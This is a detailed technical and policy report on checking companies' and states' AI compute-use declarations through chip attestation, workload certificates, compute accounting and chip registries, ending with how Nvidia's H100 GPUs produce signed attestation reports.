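# Verifying AI compute-use declarations with hardware attestation, and who can audit the roots of trust

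## What a hardware-attested compute declaration is

A compute-use declaration is a statement by a company or a state about which workloads its AI chips ran and how much computation each one took. A declaration is hardware-attested when the chips produce signed evidence that an outsider can check it against. The signing technique, called attestation, is already in common use. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists related techniques in iPhones, in Google's data centres and in video games, where they help keep out cheaters. Using attestation to check a data centre owner's declarations is a newer idea and still mostly a proposal.

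Suppose a company has a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip. At the end of a 90-day quarter, it declares that the cluster spent 20 days training one language model and 70 days answering users' requests. The company is the declaring party. The verifier is a regulator, or another state under a treaty, that wants evidence beyond the company's word.

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the formula C = N × L × H × U for training compute. N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, and U the share of that peak which the chips reach on average. The Commission's worked example uses 989 trillion operations per second for an H100 and 50% utilisation. With those values, the 20 declared days come to about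 8.5 × 10^24 operations, and 24 days would come to about 1.03 × 10^25. If the company had trained for 24 days, it would only need to record four of them as serving to declare the lower figure.

Those four days matter in European law. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 operations counts as having "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider then has extra duties, such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Article 52 requires the provider, which calculates the total itself, to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may use any estimation method that is accurate, "in the providers' best judgement", to within 30% of the figure it reports, as long as it documents its assumptions. It could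 therefore honestly report 8.5 × 10^24 operations when the true figure was as high as 1.1 × 10^25.

The Commission can check such a figure. Since August 2026 it can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines, and its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for source code, model weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and send in independent experts. But none of these rules requires evidence from the chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU Act, the American Executive Order 14110 (which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025) and Britain's voluntary arrangements all relied on self-reported figures and set up no independent technical means of checking them. The EU threshold may change, but a higher one would still rely on self-reporting. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated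 regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the current threshold within months and noted that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that AI developers should make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can make more or less likely. Two of their recommendations bear on compute-use declarations. One is security features for AI chips, and the other is a trial in which a laboratory would measure the computing power behind a single project in great detail. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, lists the amount of compute, and its split between training and serving, among the things that outsiders could verify now or soon.

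The split may be harder than that suggests, because the law classifies a computation by its purpose. If a provider uses a model to generate text and then trains on that text, the computation counts towards the threshold unless the text is publicly accessible. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and keeps 10, and all 100 count. Evaluations and failed experiments do not count. A chip does much the same work whether it is generating training text or answering a customer. So even perfect evidence that the cluster ran a finished model for 70 days would not show how the provider used the output.

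### Attestation, step by step

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* describes the roles and messages of attestation without tying them to any one make of processor. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards.

The process starts in the factory, where each chip receives a private key, called its attestation key, and the vendor issues a certificate for the matching public key. Only a holder of the private key can produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can check. If the vendor generates the private key outside the chip and copies it in, everyone who could have seen it on the way must also be trusted. Alternatively, the chip may generate the key internally and never release it. Birkholz and colleagues think this may lessen the problem, though the vendor must still make sure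 that nobody tricks it into certifying a public key of their own.

When the chip powers up, it first runs code from read-only memory fixed in the silicon. The rest of the software then starts in stages, which can use secure boot, measurement, or both. Under secure boot, a stage runs the next one only if an approved key has signed it. To measure the software, a stage hashes the next one before running it and stores the hash where the next one cannot rewrite it. These measurements can be sent outside the machine, whereas secure boot alone gives an outsider nothing to examine because its checks happen inside.

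A hash function H turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, and a good function makes it infeasible to find two inputs that share one. To cover several stages with one value, the chip feeds each result into the next calculation (the sign || means "followed by"):

m1 = H(0 || stage 1)

m2 = H(m1 || stage 2)

m3 = H(m2 || stage 3)

In a toy version, each stage is a two-digit number instead of a program, and H squares its input and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The approved software is 12, 34 and 56. Somebody then changes stage 2 from 34 to 35.

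| | Approved software | Stage 2 altered |
|---|---|---|
| m1 | H(0012) = 47 | H(0012) = 47 |
| m2 | H(4734) = 70 | H(4735) = 33 |
| m3 | H(7056) = 43 | H(3356) = 66 |

Stage 3 is identical in both columns, but the last value still changes from 43 to 66. The altered stage can't remove its hash from the chain afterwards, because stage 1 hashed it before it ran and later code can only add to the chain.

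The toy function is too weak for real use because square numbers leave only 49 different remainders after division by 97, which makes it easy to find a substitute input that gives the same output. For example, changing stage 2 to 72 still gives 70 for m2 and 43 for m3. A standard function such as SHA-256 has 2^256 possible outputs, roughly 10^77, and nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute. A single final value shows that something changed but not where, so devices often send the separate stage hashes as well, and the verifier recomputes the chain from them.

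The code in read-only memory measures stage 1, and nothing measures that code. Birkholz and colleagues call such components "roots of trust". No evidence about them exists, so somebody, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for them.

To collect the evidence, the verifier sends the chip a new random number. The chip puts that number into an attestation report with its identity, firmware versions and measurements, then signs the report with the attestation key. Because nobody could have predicted the number, the chip must have signed the report after the request, and the owner cannot replay last month's report. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the measurements may be much older than the signature. For example, if a chip started on the first day of the quarter and the request comes on day 60, the report has a new signature, but its measurements date from the first day.

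The verifier then checks that the vendor's root key signed the certificate of an intermediate key, that the intermediate key signed the certificate of this chip's key, and that the chip's key signed the report. It also compares the measurements with reference values, which are the results that approved firmware and software should give. In the toy case, the reference value is 43, so a report with 66 fails.

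Both checks typically depend on the same company, because the vendor both certifies the key and publishes the reference values for its firmware. A verifier who has never seen the code behind a reference value learns only that the chip runs what the vendor intended. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes many of the specifications in this field, acknowledges in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a hash of any software becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something real, such as an audit or public code.

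### Protected memory and the security co-processor

The evidence described so far covers how a machine started, but a verifier also cares about what happens once the workload is running. On an ordinary server, the administrator controls the operating system, or the hypervisor that divides one machine among several customers, and either can read and change the memory of any program it hosts. An owner could start the approved software, obtain a good report and then alter the software in memory.

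Protected memory is meant to close that gap. The processor encrypts certain regions of memory with keys that the operating system cannot access, and prevents the rest of the machine from tampering with those regions. A confidential virtual machine is one that runs inside such a region and can request an attestation report about itself. The administrator can still shut it down or deny it resources, but should not be able to read or alter its contents.

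Some part of the chip has to hold those keys and set up the regions, because the arrangement keeps the main operating system out. Many processors use a security co-processor for this, a small processor beside the main cores with its own firmware. It starts before the main cores, checks the code they will load, and signs the reports. AMD's server processors work this way. The co-processor's firmware is small compared with an operating system, but all the software above it depends on it.

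AI work complicates attestation because the data leaves the main processor. A program in a confidential virtual machine sends its data to an accelerator over a connection that the host controls. Newer accelerators can attest themselves to the virtual machine and encrypt the traffic between the two, so the host's operating system carries data it cannot read. This removes the host's operating system from the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. The base still includes the firmware and silicon of two chips, often from two vendors. A flaw in how the server processor sets up protected memory can therefore undermine evidence about the accelerator, even if the accelerator is sound. The Trusted Computing Group adds that side channels, which let a malicious host infer or influence protected work through indirect signs, remain a real risk.

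### What a valid report proves

A valid report establishes only that a key certified by the vendor signed these measurements after the verifier chose its random number. To conclude that the chip started the approved software, the verifier must also assume that the key never left the chip and that the code in read-only memory measured stage 1 accurately.

A report does not show that the approved firmware is free of flaws. Flawed firmware still matches its reference hash, so the chip passes until somebody finds the flaw and the vendor withdraws the reference value. The Trusted Computing Group notes that some vulnerabilities could cause a device to misreport its own state, so the verifier could not rely on the device's own report to detect them. A report also does not show that the silicon matches its design, because the measurements cover code. If someone altered the circuit that computes or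 signs the measurements, the report would look the same.

A report about one chip gives no information about any other, and for the company with the 10,000 processors this may be the largest gap in the evidence. Of the terms in the Commission's formula, H is the easy one, because the certificate identifies the chip model and the peak speed follows from that. N is harder because a verifier can count the chips that respond but not those in a second building that nobody mentioned, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could rent capacity in another jurisdiction. L requires a clock that the owner cannot set, and Birkholz and colleagues observe that many protected environments today have access only to a clock outside the protected area, which they cannot trust. U requires some record of the work done, which a measurement of start-up code does not contain.

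Ordinary attestation therefore provides one of the four terms directly and helps with a second. To cover more of a declaration, the chip would have to sign a record of the computation itself. A workload certificate is such a record, showing which code, data and model were used. The number of chips would still have to come from another source, such as sales records or inspections.

### Checking the declaration and checking the signer

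"Verifying the evidence" can mean two different jobs. One is checking the declaration, which the verifier does. This is mostly arithmetic: validating signatures, comparing hashes, and adding up the hours to check the total against what the company declared. A regulator with the vendor's certificates and reference values can do it from a desk, and has to repeat it for every declaration.

An auditor does the other job, which is to check the hardware and firmware that sign the declaration. The auditor wants the firmware's source code, a reproducible build so that outsiders can compile that source into exactly the binary that ships, the contents of the read-only memory, and some reason to believe that the factory made the chip the engineers designed. The vendor holds nearly all of this. Auditors have to repeat the work for each new chip and, in principle, each firmware update, but not for each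 declaration.

Success in one job does not ensure success in the other. Suppose the company produces 10,000 valid reports and the hours add up. If an auditor later finds a flaw that let the owner run code the chip never measured, every signature remains valid, but the reports are much weaker evidence. Even a clean audit would not show whether the company trained its model on other chips.

Existing rules help outsiders with the first job more than the second. The access powers in the Commission's implementing regulation apply to the model provider and, on their face, do not extend to the chipmaker's firmware source code. The UN board thinks rival states would need multilateral auditing of both software and hardware to gain confidence that no secret backdoor exists. The Trusted Computing Group, writing for cloud customers, proposes cheaper routes. A vendor could undergo one vetted audit that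 all its customers rely on, or publish its binaries with a transparency log, a public record that nobody can secretly edit. As the group says, the log does not guarantee that anyone has read the code, but it makes it hard for an operator to deploy a malicious build and then hide it.

### When the owner is the party under examination

The commercial market built these tools for a different purpose, to protect customers' data from the companies that host it. A hospital that rents computing power, for example, does not want the cloud company, or a rogue employee there, to read its patients' records, so it relies on the chip vendor for protection. The host may own the machine, but it has a business to protect and usually has good reason to help the customer feel safe.

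In verification, the declaring party is the one under suspicion. It chose the software, owns the chips, keeps them in its own building for years, and has a motive to falsify the evidence. It can hire specialists and buy spare chips to practise on, while the verifier may never touch the hardware.

Attestation designs sometimes already treat a device's owner as a possible attacker. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many cases, such as phones, the owner must not be able to extract the device's keys. In one of their use cases, a manufacturer ships a machine-learning model inside a product and wants to hide it from attackers, possibly including the customer who bought the product. But a person who cheats at a video game has modest means and does little damage. The devices covered by a compute-use declaration are also always on somebody else's premises. This matters because, as Birkholz and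 colleagues point out, physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier might trust devices on its own premises but not the same model of device elsewhere.

The change of opponent also changes which flaws matter. Any leak from protected memory harms a hospital because it needs secrecy, but the verifier needs the evidence to be true. A side channel that exposes patient records therefore doesn't affect a declaration about computing hours. If a side channel exposes the attestation key, the declaration can no longer be trusted, because the owner can sign anything with that key.

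CNAS warns that commercial mechanisms of this kind are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Ansari judges attestation similarly and calls the gap between what cloud providers deploy and what could resist a state substantial but narrowing. Since no chip is likely to be tamper-proof against a government, he recommends aiming for tamper-evident hardware, which leaves traces of tampering for inspectors to find.

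Even without a physical attack, attestation is harder to trust when the declaring party makes its own chips. The Trusted Computing Group explains that customers take some comfort when the chip vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies, because collusion is then less likely, but notes that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. If such a provider declares its compute use, it owns the root key that certifies its own evidence. Its reports could pass every check a verifier can run, and the verifier would still be relying on the company's word unless an auditor had inspected the company from the inside.

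Experts disagree about how useful hardware could ever be for verification between rival states. In the UN board's brief, the most optimistic estimate is that a system in production at scale would take two years and cost tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it is impossible.

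## Workload certificates signed by AI chips

A workload certificate would extend ordinary attestation, which covers how a chip started, to what the chip did afterwards. For a training run, it might contain hashes of the code, the data and the finished model, a list of the chips used, and the number of hours they ran.

In principle, a declaring party could produce such evidence without trusted hardware by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was carried out correctly without revealing the inputs. Ansari (2026) reports in *Beyond Training* that researchers have demonstrated such proofs for small models, but that for frontier models the extra computing and delay are orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable. Proposals for large-scale training therefore rely on the chips to keep the records.

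### Snapshots of model weights

Shavit (2023) proposed an early scheme of this kind in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The scheme uses the weights of the model being trained, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so the training software gives each chip a share of the weights and updates every share after each step. At any moment, the chip's memory therefore holds an up-to-date share of the weights produced by the training run.

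Under the scheme, the chip's firmware would pause work at random moments, once every ten days on average in Shavit's example. It would copy the chip's share of the weights to storage the owner controls and compute a hash of the copy. The chip would either store the hash in on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because the owner could otherwise swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot. When the verifier later asks for the weights behind a hash, only the originals will match it.

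A share of the weights reveals little by itself, so the owner must also keep a training transcript. This contains the settings, the data in the order it was used, and copies of the whole model saved at intervals, known as checkpoints. Repeating the entire run to check the transcript would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and checks whether the result is close to the declared checkpoint. The verifier can't require an exact match, because hardware noise makes even identical training runs diverge. To keep the model and data secret, the two sides would do this on a small, isolated cluster that both trust.

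The transcript check is the least settled part of the scheme. Shavit adapted it from proof-of-learning, a method for showing who trained a model, which other researchers had already found ways to fool. His version faces a stronger opponent, who has the true transcript and may be willing to use more computing on a forgery than the real run took. As one defence, the firmware would log a hash of the data and settings before training starts. The owner cannot yet know which weights a snapshot will record, so it cannot prepare a false transcript that leads to them. Shavit would also require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate from a short seed. Otherwise, an owner could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. He left a provably secure method to future work.

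Remote reports would not be enough against a determined state either. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation, but expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector can find. Inspectors would therefore examine a random sample of chips, checking each one's serial number and stored hashes and looking for signs of tampering.

Inspectors can check a small sample of chips if the forbidden run is large. Snapshots from before a run crosses the threshold are not evidence of a violation, so Shavit aims to catch runs of at least twice the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 operations, and a company with 100,000 H100s completes the second half of a run of 2 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. Even at full speed, that takes about 3,900 of its chips. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips, or 3.7% of all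 the company's chips, will hold at least one incriminating hash. Inspecting 62 randomly chosen chips gives inspectors a slightly better than 90% chance of finding at least one such hash. Shavit's own figure for a run of about this size is 771 inspections a year. For 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimated 232,000 inspections a year. That would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

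AI chips also run other jobs, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish these jobs from AI training. Until somebody finds one, he would exempt some chips from logging. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the owner allows the verifier to monitor.

### The RAND protocol

Shavit's scheme leaves traces for inspectors to interpret, whereas *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines a protocol in which the cluster issues a signed record of each job. This working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, has not yet had formal peer review. It treats chip-signed certificates as one of six approaches to verification, alongside separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes.

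The protocol requires secure boot that is at least tamper-evident on both the AI chips and the ordinary processors that direct them. This is meant to ensure that every machine runs system software (firmware and an operating system) that carries out the protocol. Protected memory would help but is optional. The vendor usually decides which software secure boot accepts. If the verifier distrusts the vendor, Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to revoke the vendor's keys and let the verifier approve the software instead. They also want evidence that the approved firmware stayed in place between checks, when an owner could otherwise remove it. One option is a hardware counter that goes up with every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware.

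When loading a job, the operator attaches a label in a fixed format. In it, the operator specifies whether the job is training or inference (running a finished model), and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. The code needs no separate label, because loading it onto the machine declares it.

The system software then checks the label against the code and the activity in memory. During training, for example, the chips regularly combine their results so that they all update the weights identically, and the memory labelled as weights should be involved in those exchanges. Training code should also divide into three parts, which compute the model's error on a batch of data, work out how each weight contributed to the error, and adjust the weights by a simple rule. A job labelled as training that only loaded finished weights from a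 disguised data file would not fit that structure.

There is some evidence that training can be recognised without inspecting the software. Ansari describes classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. But those jobs came from cooperative users, and nobody had systematically tested the classifiers on jobs designed to evade them.

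The software has to examine activity inside the cluster. Baker and colleagues reject the simpler approach of treating whatever enters the cluster as the data and whatever leaves it as the weights, because an owner could encode forbidden weights in ordinary-looking output and recover them elsewhere. A model running inside the cluster can also generate training data, which then never enters from outside. The paper lists detecting disguised weights and data as an unsolved problem.

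These checks can run in three ways. The system software can run them during the job. The verifier can run its own tests in protected memory, which hides the tests from the owner and the model from the verifier. Or the software can log the relevant data and sign a certificate for it, and the verifier can test the data later in protected memory or on a jointly trusted cluster. Tests on the declared models can run in the same ways. A verifier might run a safety evaluation or check that a model scores below an agreed limit on a dangerous task. The program can report only a pass or a fail, so that the test can't be used to extract the model.

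A certificate also has to cover the right set of chips. Suppose 900 chips in a cluster run the required software and 100 do not. The 100 could exchange data with the others without logging it, and an ordinary processor outside the system could send a compliant chip instructions that leave no record. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip ask its neighbours for a credential signed by the verifier before working with them. Alternatively, the processor in charge could list every chip's identity in the certificate, which would reveal an unauthorised addition or omission. These safeguards must last for the whole job, because someone could connect a different chip after the first check. Encrypted links, repeated challenges or tamper-evident cameras could help guard against this.

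Linked certificates might also help with the legal distinction between training and serving. If an inference certificate and a later training certificate contained the same hash of the generated text, the match would show that the text had become training data and that the computation used to generate it probably counted towards the EU threshold. Editing the text before training would break the match, unless the editing also took place on chips that issue certificates.

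The trusted computing base has to do much more in this protocol than in ordinary attestation. Software that only measures the next stage of start-up can be short, but this protocol's system software has to interpret arbitrary AI jobs, recognise attempts to disguise them, and record the results accurately, and an auditor would have to check all of that software.

A verifier may still want to repeat parts of a declared run, which also brings back some of Shavit's difficulties. Baker and colleagues list further tests for a forged transcript, such as whether the verifier can confirm that the data order is random and whether a checkpoint shows signs of having memorised the data it was last trained on. Researchers have tried these tests in only a few experiments. A fixed random order is also impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning.

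### Certificates that go missing

A set of certificates can be incomplete even if every certificate in it is authentic. If a company runs 40 jobs and hands over 39 certificates, all 39 signatures will be valid. Baker and colleagues propose four ways to detect the missing certificate, and a verifier could combine them.

The most direct method is a secure counter. The chip counts the certificates it has issued or begun, using storage that can only count upwards, such as tiny fuses burned inside the chip. As in an attestation report, the chip signs its count together with the verifier's random number, so the owner can't pass off an older, lower count as current. In the example, the count is 40, and the company has to account for the last job. The count includes certificates still in progress because an owner could otherwise keep one out of the count by cutting the power just before it was complete.

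Chips without that kind of storage could instead keep their certificates in continuously powered memory. Ordinary memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a restart would delete the certificates. To check that no restart has happened, the verifier can give the chip a password at start-up and ask for it back at the end of the quarter, or the system software can record the time since the last start. However, data centres restart machines for repairs and updates, and the company would have to explain each restart.

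In compute accounting, each certificate includes the amount of computation it covers, for example in chip-hours, and the verifier compares the total with what the company's chips could have done. If the verifier knows how many chips there are and how long they ran, the company must hand over every certificate to account for all the hours.

Offline licensing gives the owner a reason to hand over the certificates. Chips would submit them at intervals and lose some functions if no confirmation came back in time. Ansari describes an earlier RAND design in which a chip falls to 1% of its computing performance when its licence expires, and compares the design to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for a fee. Licensing also works on chips that the verifier cannot find, because a hidden cluster would stop being useful once its licences ran out. For these chips, the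 licensing mechanism itself has to resist tampering by the owner. Tamper-evident hardware is not enough, because nobody inspects a hidden chip for signs of tampering.

Whoever issues the licences gains power over other people's computers. A state could withhold them in a dispute that has nothing to do with AI, and Ansari expects many countries to find this unacceptable. Baker and colleagues propose requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. They also describe a milder version, in which a known group of the owner's chips grants the licences while the verifier watches their communications. The verifier would learn of every licence but could not refuse one.

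### Compute accounting with numbers

A company with 25,000 H100s has 25,000 × 90 × 24 = 54 million chip-hours available in a 90-day quarter. If it hands over certificates for 43.2 million of them, or 80%, the other 10.8 million are unexplained.

The missing hours contain 3.9 × 10^10 chip-seconds. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed, the chips could have performed about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in that time. That is enough to train a model past the EU threshold of 10^25, even though four fifths of the company's record is in order.

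A run of 10^25 operations would need 6.9 million chip-hours at the same speed, so the certificates must cover just over 87% of the total to rule one out within the quarter. The requirement is stricter for larger clusters and reaches 98.7% for 250,000 chips. Small gaps also add up, because the law counts a model's training compute cumulatively. If the company with 25,000 chips left only 5% of its chip-hours unexplained each quarter, the missing hours would be enough for more than 10^25 operations within three quarters.

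A gap in the certificates does not prove that anyone cheated, because chips break, wait for repairs and sit idle between jobs. Without a certificate, a verifier cannot tell an idle hour from an hour of hidden work. An accounting system would therefore need the chips to certify their idle time as well, or some other evidence that they were switched off.

The certified hours must also fit the declared work. A job that occupies twice as many chip-hours as it needs leaves room for other work inside it. For accounting with external meters, Baker and colleagues give a formula that would serve here too:

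chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Suppose the company's certificates show 14 million chip-hours for a declared run of 10^25 operations. At 40% utilisation, the run accounts for 6.9 million, and the company has to explain the other 7.1 million. The result depends heavily on the utilisation figure, which Baker and colleagues say can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. They recommend a high estimate, so that a company can't pass off undeclared work as inefficiency. However, an honest company with slow software will then also appear to have unexplained chip-hours.

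Even if chips counted their own operations, the two parties would have to agree on which number to declare. During training, chips often recompute intermediate results because fetching stored ones would take longer. A hardware counter includes these repeated operations, but an estimate of the unique operations a model requires leaves them out. If the certificates measure time, the verifier also has to rule out overclocking, because a chip running above its rated speed does more work per hour than the accounts allow for.

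### Chips that nobody declared

All of these calculations require knowing the number of chips. Shavit wanted an international directory of owners that would track each AI chip from the factory to the data centre and record every resale. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips at the required level of miniaturisation, so new chips are fairly easy to count. The directory would be less help with chips already sold.

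*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. It concludes that as dangerous models come to need less computing, enforcement is most likely to fail at finding hidden chips. Inspectors can shut down a known facility as a last resort, and governments can monitor the few companies that make AI chips, but a hidden cluster becomes harder to find as it gets smaller. The proposals nevertheless focus on controlling chips that the verifier already knows about.

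The figures come largely from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is, and Epoch's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, contains 15% of the chips. Shavit's estimate of 232 inspectors assumed a world stock of 10 million chips, about half the current stock, and the number of inspections grows roughly in line with the stock.

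Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, an image classifier identified every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s, but none of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same type of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection limit of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. The limit also assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is, they say, nobody can fully rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

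Whether a hidden site of that size matters depends on the rule's compute threshold. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, 10,000 H100s reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations in 29 days, and even 1,000 reach it in under ten months. Two of the eight proposals would prohibit only runs above 10^27 operations. 10,000 chips would take almost eight years to reach that level, although 100,000 could do so in under ten months. Certificates from declared chips are therefore more persuasive when the threshold is high, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect thresholds to fall because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability.

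### What exists so far

Parts of the proposal are already in use. Baker and colleagues report that developers released a limited, open-source tool for workload certificates in 2023, and that the UK AI Security Institute has run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot used the protected-memory features of existing hardware to try out testing a model without exposing it, which the RAND protocol also requires. However, a safety evaluation does not show how the company used the rest of its chips.

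Ansari examined the AI services of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in September 2026 and found that none attaches a hardware-backed certificate to each output. The closest equivalents come from Anthropic and Google, which sign a model's intermediate reasoning so that their own systems can detect changes when a customer sends it back. An outsider can't use those signatures to establish which model ran on which chip. Academic designs go further. Laminator, from 2025, ties together an input, a model and its output in a single attestation, and PAL*M builds on protected memory in a similar way. Ansari still rates certificates for individual outputs as needing research and development, which on his scale means roughly five to ten years.

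His taxonomy of April 2026 covers the wider field. In it, Ansari sorted 20 hardware-level mechanisms into four levels of readiness. "Requires R&D" there means that a mechanism is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. The ratings most relevant to compute-use declarations are these:

| Mechanism | Rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Currently deployable |
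| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Recognising training from power and network signals | Currently deployable with cooperative users; near-term against evasion |
| Registry of chips and owners | Near-term |
| Attestation of workloads in protected memory | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training, including Shavit's scheme | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
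| Licences enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
| Training that needs several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

Ansari based these ratings on published studies and took the more cautious view where they disagreed. The ratings summarise expert opinion, so they are weaker evidence than a test. They still suggest that a regulator could use the administrative tools now, whereas nearly everything that would let a chip certify its own work is unfinished. Operation counting is not ready either. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging software, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. He cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms, and that the new chips would need another four years to become widespread.

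Existing hardware may cause a longer delay. Baker and colleagues expect the security features in current and next-generation chips to be inadequate, partly because companies face commercial pressure to prioritize speed and early release over security. Vendors can fix some flaws with firmware updates, but not flaws in read-only memory or the circuits. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Partly for that reason, they also consider separate monitoring devices that owners could add to their existing chips.

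In April, Ansari wrote that protected memory on AI chips worked only for jobs on a single chip, which would exclude any frontier training run. That limit has since eased. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer Nvidia generation that also encrypts the links between chips in a multi-chip system. Most of the practical work still concerns inference. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft and OpenAI are working to bring protected memory into their inference services, as are Amazon and Anthropic. It lists secure designs for training among possible projects for researchers, and calls the gap between demonstrations and production systems substantial.

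## Attestation in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, used as AI chips) can already sign attestation reports, though not workload certificates. Nvidia introduced the feature in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in Blackwell, which includes the B200, and in Rubin, the newest generation. The reports are part of a mode that Nvidia calls confidential computing, in which the GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with the host processor and blocks the host's operating system from accessing most of the GPU's memory.

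Much of what outsiders know about how this system works internally comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University. They pieced together a description from Nvidia's patents, talks and open-source driver code, and ran tests on an H100.

### How the GPU starts

Three small processors inside the H100 set up confidential computing. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware that runs next. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the chip and takes commands from the driver, the software a computer uses to control its GPU. Nvidia designed the third processor, SEC2, specifically for confidential computing. It verifies and decrypts incoming data and wipes memory that a program has finished using.

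According to an Nvidia engineer on the company's developer forum, the FSP starts first, then the GSP, then SEC2, unless the system has a separate Microchip security chip outside the GPU. In that case, the Microchip chip starts before the FSP, and both it and the FSP's own read-only memory check the FSP's firmware.

The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, which places it in unprotected memory and sends the FSP its address, hash and signature. The FSP copies the first part of the firmware into the GPU, checks Nvidia's signature and lets it run. That part then checks and loads the rest. The host therefore delivers the firmware but can't alter it without invalidating the signature. From Blackwell onwards, the driver can also start the GSP through SEC2. Gu and colleagues suspect that Nvidia is gradually moving security functions to SEC2.

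Nvidia's public documents do not settle which processor produces the attestation report. Nvidia's engineers said in a 2023 talk that the FSP does, while the company's patents describe SEC2 doing it. The device identity certificate refers to the GSP's read-only memory. Gu and colleagues think the choice between the FSP and SEC2 makes no difference to security, because both are inside the trusted boundary. But an auditor would still need to know which processor produces the report to decide which firmware to read first.

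Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its early firmware to derive the attestation key, so different firmware produces a different key. The GPU then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. This ties each report to a particular chip and the firmware that started it. The earlier concern about who could have copied the identity key in the factory remains.

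### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a confidential virtual machine controls one of the company's H100s, and a checking program inside that virtual machine wants to know whether the GPU is genuine. Gu and colleagues describe the following steps:

1. The program collects five certificates. The GPU supplies those for its attestation key and identity key, and the driver supplies three more that lead up to Nvidia's root key. The program swaps the root certificate for its own copy, in case someone has compromised the driver. It also asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the others.
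2. The program sends the GPU a new random number and requests a report.
3. The GPU returns 64 records, signed with the attestation key. Each record holds the hash of one measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, which is the GPU's built-in start-up firmware.
4. The program uses those versions to download two files of reference values, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, and checks Nvidia's signature on each.
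5. The program compares the measurements with the reference values. If one differs, the GPU fails. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU to a ready state.

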